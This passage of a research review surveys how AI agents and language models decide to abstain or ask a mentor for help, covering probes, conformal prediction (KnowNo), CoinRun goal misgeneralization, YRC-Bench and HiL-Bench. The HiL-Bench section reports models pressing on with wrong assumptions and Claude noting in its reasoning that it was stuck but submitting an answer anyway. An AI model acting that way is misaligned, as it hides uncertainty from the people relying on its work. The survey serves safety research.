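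Liu and colleagues interrupted these failed attempts and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the circular attempts, the model could correctly decline at some point. They also trained a linear classifier, called a probe, on the numbers inside each network as it reasoned. By the end of the reasoning, most probes could distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems with over 80% accuracy.

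They used the probe to detect signs that a problem was unsolvable and then steer the model towards declining to answer. On the unsolvable problems, abstention rose from 16.9% to 60.9% for R1-Distill-Llama-8B and from 54.2% to 78.2% for Qwen3-14B, while accuracy on solvable problems fell by less than two points. This is a much better trade-off than the fine-tuned models achieved, and it suggests that many failures to abstain come from how a model uses information it has already computed.

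However, the probe is more like the oracle from the image experiments than a detector of novel inputs. Liu and colleagues trained it on 2,000 pairs of solvable and unsolvable problems from the same collection as the test problems, and the flaws in that collection are of five kinds. The probe also gave useful results on a second set of unanswerable word problems, but these were also mathematical. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) similarly reports that a probe for predicting wrong answers transfers well between school arithmetic and olympiad problems.

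Instructions are an easier way to use the same latent ability. Kirichenko and colleagues found that both ordinary and reasoning models abstained more often when a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the user's question, described when to decline. The prompt caused few additional refusals of answerable questions. As with the warning in Kim and Jung's test, the prompt's writer had to know in advance what kinds of unanswerable question to describe.

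## Agents that ask for help when their model does not apply

An agent chooses a series of actions, such as a robot's movements or the commands in a software project, and each action affects what happens next. One mistake can prevent an agent from continuing, as when a robot misjudges a ledge and falls, whereas a classifier that mislabels one photograph can still label the next one correctly. An agent's equivalent of a reject option is to ask a mentor (a person or a more capable system) to choose the next action.

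### A pessimistic agent

Most learning agents improve by trial and error, which works poorly when some errors are permanent. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, describe an agent with two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Nothing in the agent's experience shows which is which. No learning rule can solve this problem alone, but the agent can solve it by asking a mentor who knows the answer.

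*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) presents an idealised agent that decides when to defer to a mentor. The agent starts with a list of world-models, each of which gives the probability of every observation and reward after any sequence of actions, and it updates each model's weight by Bayes' rule. To choose an action, it takes the most probable models until their combined weight exceeds a chosen share β, such as 99%. It values each plan at its lowest expected reward under any of those models, then picks the plan with the highest value. It defers to the mentor if that value is zero, or if the mentor would do sufficiently better according to a random draw from the agent's beliefs.

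Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least about as well as the mentor, and that its rate of asking approaches zero. Their safety theorem concerns any event that has never happened, such as a laboratory fire, even if the designers never thought to describe it. The probability that the agent ever causes the event for the first time, without the mentor choosing the action, is at most

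(1 − β)/(c × w).

Here w is the prior weight of the true world-model. The proof also uses an altered copy of that model, with prior weight c × w, which makes the same predictions until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Until the event happens, no evidence can distinguish the copy from the original, so the ratio of their weights stays fixed. If β is high enough, the copy remains among the models the agent considers. Any plan that causes the event therefore has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses another plan or asks the mentor.

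Suppose w is one in a thousand and c is one in a hundred. Limiting the risk to 1% then requires a β of 99.99999%. Cohen and Hutter point out that letting the mentor choose actions for a period before the agent takes over could raise the true model's weight. But if the true model is not on the list, w is zero and the bound provides no guarantee. The assumption that the list includes the true model is called realizability. This assumption would be fairly harmless if the list contained all computable world-models, but no practical computer could do the necessary calculations.

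### When the true environment is not among the models

The catch-all hypothesis is meant for this situation. Developers could try to supply it with a learned unknown class, by training an extra output on situations that the agent's models handle badly and having the agent ask for help whenever that output is high. This may well make the agent safer, but it does not restore the guarantee.

The proof requires every item on the list to predict what will follow each action. An unknown class makes no such predictions, so the agent can't calculate a plan's expected reward under it or update its weight by Bayes' rule.

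The designers could fill this gap by assuming that "something else" gives zero reward whatever the agent does. The agent would then ask the mentor whenever it included this item among the models it considered, because every plan would have a worst-case value of zero. The item would have no effect when its weight was too low for inclusion, so the agent's safety would depend entirely on the unknown class giving it enough weight in novel situations. The image experiments suggest that the unknown class would often fail to do so when a novel situation resembles a familiar one, and the agent would then act on a model that doesn't apply.

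A model can be wrong about a situation that looks familiar, so even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would miss some cases where the agent needs help. For example, a bridge with a cracked support may produce the same camera image as a sound one. The agent could discover the difference when its prediction failed, but only after it had moved onto the bridge.

Cohen and Hutter's bound covers the agent's whole lifetime, but a detector's miss rate applies to each encounter, so the chance of at least one miss grows with the number of encounters. A detector that misses 1% of dangerous novelties has a 63% chance of missing at least one in a hundred independent encounters.

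A guarantee would be possible if the output were always high when the agent's models failed and the mentor always handled those cases safely. But assuming this replaces the assumption that the list contains the true environment with an equally strong one about inputs that nobody has collected.

### Guarantees based on similarity

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) describes an agent that does not use a list of world-models. The agent tries to maximise the product of its chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step. This goal is demanding because an agent that is 99.9% safe at each step has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps.

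They assume instead that the agent can transfer what it learns between similar situations. If the mentor would take some action in situation x′, then taking that action in situation x instead of the mentor's own choice there changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most

L × (distance between x and x′),

where L is a constant. Even with this assumption, they prove that in general an agent must either keep asking at a constant rate or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, although the mentor never would. The result becomes positive if the mentor's behaviour follows a rule from a learnable family. A finite VC dimension is enough if an adversary can't choose the inputs too precisely. The agent's total extra risk compared with the mentor then approaches zero as the number of steps grows, and so does its rate of asking.

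The 2025 paper extends this result to agents that also seek reward in a world where some actions are irreversible. It bounds how far the agent's reward falls below the mentor's on average. This bound shrinks slowly when a situation takes many dimensions to describe. Ignoring smaller factors, halving the bound takes 16 times as many steps with one dimension and about four million times as many with ten.

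These theorems don't require listing the true environment, but they need a distance measure that reflects which actions are safe. A network that gives dogs and cats the same features would put a dog and a cat at distance zero, even if the safe way to approach them differed. The agent doesn't have to know L, but the assumption has to hold for the distances it uses, including distances to situations it has never met.

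### Asking for help in CoinRun

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested requests for help in CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. The coin was always at the far right during training but could be anywhere during testing, when the agent often jumped over it and kept running right. The agent had learned a goal that matched the intended one only in training, which is called goal misgeneralization. The mentor was a second agent, trained with coins in random places, that supplied one action per request.

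Five of the triggers measured the agent's uncertainty about its next action, for example by the probability of its most likely action. All five performed about equally well, and better than playing without help. But the agent asked for help mostly when it reached the right-hand wall, after passing the coin. It rarely asked when it reached a coin in the middle of the level, perhaps because it was still confident about running right.

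Trinh and colleagues then tried Deep SVDD, an anomaly detector that learns to pack familiar observations into a small sphere and scores new ones by their distance from its centre. Deep SVDD did better than the uncertainty triggers, especially when applied to the agent's internal features instead of the raw image. However, asking for help at random clearly beat the uncertainty triggers at the same rate of asking, and roughly matched Deep SVDD. Trinh and colleagues suspect random requests did well because many came early in the level, before the agent had made its mistake.

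Two help policies were trained on the test levels themselves to find out how much better a trigger could be. Both did far better than every other method and also did better than the mentor playing alone. One policy, which saw the game image, asked for help on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent.

The other policy received only the original agent's internal features, and it asked less often when the coin was present (6.1% of steps) than when it was absent (13.4%). It had learned to ask near ledges, where many of the test coins were. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features did not represent the coin. Running right had always been enough in training, so the agent never needed to detect the coin.

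The second policy shows how well a learned trigger can work when it is trained on the same shift it is tested on. It succeeded by learning where help was usually worthwhile, without detecting anything novel. If the coins had moved away from the ledges, that rule would probably have stopped working.

### Nineteen environments

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) introduced a broader test called YRC-Bench, with 19 environments that include grid mazes, video games and simulated robot-arm tasks. In each one, a novice agent has mastered its training tasks and must then handle larger mazes, harder levels or unfamiliar objects. An expert is available during the test, but the novice has never worked with it before. The score includes a penalty for each step the expert takes, and the final result combines scores over a range of penalty sizes.

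The study compared 23 methods and more than 2,600 trained policies. No method came first in more than three environments. In several environments, asking at random with a probability chosen in advance beat more sophisticated methods. Uncertainty triggers significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in 10 environments, unlike in the earlier CoinRun study. But the paper's appendix describes the anomaly rule backwards, with the agent asking when the anomaly score is low. If the code does the same, the comparison is unfair to Deep SVDD.

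A developer has to set each trigger's threshold without seeing the test, so Danesh and colleagues simulated the shift by using a half-trained agent as the novice and the real novice as its expert. Choosing the threshold on the real test made little difference in most environments, but replacing the trigger with a policy trained on the test made a substantial difference in 10 of the 19 environments. The triggers themselves were therefore a greater weakness than the choice of threshold.

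The gap was largest for the robot arm. When the arm packed pairs of objects into boxes, the worst test-trained policy scored 0.83, while the best ordinary trigger scored 0.73. In the other four robot-arm tasks, even the worst test-trained policy scored at least 21% to 40% higher than the alternatives. In 15 of the 19 environments, test-trained policies did better with the raw observations than with only the novice's internal features. This fits the CoinRun finding that an agent's features can leave out relevant information.

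Ordinary triggers came close to the test-trained policies in three environments: a maze with a locked door, a maze with lava and a climbing game. Danesh and colleagues suggest that a simple threshold works in the lava maze because the agent's confidence drops sharply near the danger. They excluded environments in which they could not simulate the shift well enough, so the results may make methods that rely on the simulation look somewhat better than they are.

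### Learning when to ask from experience

An agent can also learn when to ask for help from records of when help was useful. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026), a robot exploring unfamiliar ground can ask a person to suggest a route. The researchers trained the trigger for these requests on 134 simulated missions, using records of how well the robot progressed alone and how much ground it covered after receiving help. They then tested it outdoors on a real four-legged robot, with 20 people taking turns supervising it while also checking photographs.

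| Measure (average per ten-minute mission) | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Alerts | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by useful help | – | 47% | 63% |
| Workload score (lower is better) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

The fixed rule sent an alert when the robot stopped moving or stopped covering new ground. With the learned trigger, the robot sent fewer alerts and explored more, so training in simulation carried over to a physical robot. However, the outdoor site had the same kinds of difficulty as the simulation, such as narrow passages and obstacles that left the robot stuck, and a stuck robot, unlike one that has fallen off a ledge, can wait for help.

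*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests whether coding agents ask for help at the right times. It removes or obscures three to five essential details in each of 300 database and software tasks. An agent usually discovers these gaps only after it starts work, and it can question a simulated colleague who knows the missing details. The table shows the share of tasks each model completed in at least one of three attempts.

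| Model | Database, all details given | Database, must ask | Software, all details given | Software, must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |

These models date from early 2026. The two GPT models rarely asked for help and usually proceeded on wrong assumptions. Claude sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer instead of asking for help.

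The benchmark also provides the best evidence that a model can learn to ask for help in one kind of task and apply this in another. The researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter model with a reward of 0.3 for each question about a real gap, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question, and a further reward at the end for the share of gaps it had found. Training only on database tasks made the model better at asking questions in software tasks, and vice versa. The researchers conclude that it had learned a general ability to recognise uncertainty it can't resolve alone. But the two sets of tasks differed more in subject than in the kind of problem, because the same process had created the gaps in both, and in both the gaps were missing, ambiguous or contradictory information.

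*Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help* (2025) reports a similar success with a simulated household robot, which had to find out which of several objects the user meant. The robot did much better than a version trained without the ability to ask, which did little better than choosing an object at random. It also did much better in scenes and tasks it had not seen in training. As in many of the coding tasks, the agent had to resolve an ambiguity but did not have to notice that its understanding of the world was wrong.

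### KnowNo and "an option not listed here"

In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) gave a robot an explicit unknown option. In their system, KnowNo, a language model suggests four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and the program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The language model then assigns a probability to each label. If a person asks the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one, the model might give 55% to the plastic bowl, 30% to the metal one and 5% to each of the other three options.

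KnowNo treats an option as plausible if its probability reaches a cutoff, which it sets by conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses example tasks with known answers. Suppose there are 400 examples and the target success rate is 85%. For each example, the program records the probability that the model gave to the correct option. It ranks these probabilities from highest to lowest and uses the 341st as the cutoff (85% of 401, rounded up). If the cutoff is 20%, both bowls remain plausible, so the robot asks. If only one option had reached 20%, the robot would have acted without asking. A person who chooses "an option not listed here" supplies the missing step.

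The method guarantees that the correct option will be among the plausible ones in at least 85% of new tasks. With a slightly stricter cutoff, Ren and colleagues can be 99% confident that this holds for their set of examples. The language model's probabilities don't have to be accurate, because a worse model only makes the robot ask for help more often. In an office kitchen, a robot using KnowNo chose correct plans 87% of the time, against a target of 85%, and asked for help in 67% of tasks. Without help, the robot chose correctly 62% of the time. When GPT-3.5 replaced the original language model, plans were still correct 87% of the time, but the robot needed help in 86% of tasks.

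The guarantee assumes that new tasks come from the same distribution as the examples and that people answer the robot's questions correctly. To complete a task, the robot must also perceive the objects correctly and carry out its chosen step. In the kitchen, it completed only 76% of tasks.

A novel task can break the guarantee without triggering a request for help. If the language model assigns 90% probability to a wrong step, that step is the only plausible option, and the robot takes it. If 20% of tasks are of a new kind that always causes this error, and the robot succeeds on 85% of the others, its overall success rate falls to 68%. The unlisted option helps only if the model gives it enough probability, and language models often fail to do this when the correct answer is missing.

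The guarantee is also an average over tasks. If 5% of the example tasks involve metal objects near a microwave, the robot could fail at every one of them and still meet its 85% target. A developer who cares most about those tasks would need to calibrate on them separately.

### Repeated chances to notice a problem

An agent may spend several steps in a novel situation before it does any harm, so even an unreliable detector might prompt it to ask for help in time. Suppose the detector misses a novel state 72% of the time, as the unknown output of Bitterwolf and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network did with CIFAR-100 pictures. If it has ten independent chances to detect the novelty, it misses all of them with probability 0.72¹⁰, or about 4%, so the agent asks for help about 96% of the time.

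But the ten chances may all fail for the same reason. If the network represents a novel object exactly like a familiar one, looking at it again won't help. The trigger then fires either at the first step or never, so ten chances still catch the problem only 28% of the time.

Most real cases probably fall between these extremes. Suppose the trigger has a 94% chance per look of missing a novel state in the harder half and a 50% chance of missing one in the easier half. The average miss rate is still 72%, but ten looks now catch 73% of the novel states, including almost all of the easier half and fewer than half of the harder one. A miss rate measured on single inputs therefore isn't enough to predict how safe an agent will be over ten steps.

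A threshold that accepts 95% of familiar states also produces 50 needless requests per 1,000 familiar steps. If one step in 1,000 is novel and the trigger detects 28% of novel steps, about one request in 180 is justified. A mentor who gets that many false alarms may start ignoring requests.

These figures also help explain why random asking does so well. An agent that asks at random on 5% of steps also makes about 50 requests per 1,000 steps, but it has no blind spot. Over ten steps in a novel situation, it has a 40% chance of asking at least once, compared with 28% for the trigger with a shared blind spot. The trigger is better only if the danger lasts six steps or fewer. Requests made after the harmful action, like those at the right-hand wall in CoinRun, are useless.

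### Ways to depend less on one trigger

Developers could combine several triggers that rely on different information, such as the raw image, the agent's uncertainty and errors in its recent predictions. The CoinRun results support including the raw image, since the agent's own features contained no sign of the coin. But false alarms add up. Three independent triggers that each accept 95% of familiar states would together produce about 143 needless requests per 1,000 steps. To keep the total at 50, each would have to accept about 98.3%, and would therefore miss more novel states. Developers also can't easily tell in advance whether the triggers will fail on different inputs. Two networks with different designs can still fail on the same inputs if they learned from the same data.

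An agent can also ask for help at random, which can catch situations that every trigger misses. The mentor's answers to these random requests give an unbiased estimate of how often the agent is wrong when it doesn't ask. But random asking offers little protection against a brief danger, since an agent that asks on 5% of steps has a 95% chance of acting without help on any particular step. The mentor must also recognise the problem when asked, and a single corrected action may not be enough.

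Limits on irreversible actions can work even when nobody notices that a situation is new. A robot might move slowly near people, and a coding agent might need permission to delete data that has no backup. In a 2022 method by Annie Xie and colleagues, which Trinh and colleagues describe, an agent learns to ask for help when it predicts that a state or action may be irreversible. Such limits seem the most useful safeguard when a single mistake could cause serious harm, because they reduce the damage from a missed detection.

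A novel situation can change which actions are irreversible. Putting a bowl in a microwave is harmless if the bowl is plastic but may start a fire if it is metal. Strict limits can also make an agent too slow to be useful. Stopping is not always safe either. In Jiang and colleagues' outdoor test, the robot took an average of 11 seconds after an alert to resume effective exploration. A car at 100 km/h travels about 300 metres in that time, so an agent that asks for help also needs a safe way to wait for it.

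Finally, an agent can learn from each novelty it finds. In Plaut and colleagues' theory, each answer from the mentor also applies to similar situations later, so the agent needs to ask less and less often. *Detecting is Easy, Adapting is Hard* (2026) describes a practical version for a controller that works from images. The method keeps the original controller and adds a separate correction for each known kind of shift, so learning a new kind does not change how the agent behaves in familiar situations. But an unfamiliar shift that resembles a known one could receive the wrong correction. Retraining on known failures can also leave many others unfixed, as it did with Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune's digit network.

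Updating helps most when the same problems recur and the first encounter does little damage. A fleet of robots could benefit more than a single robot, because all of them could learn from one robot's failure.
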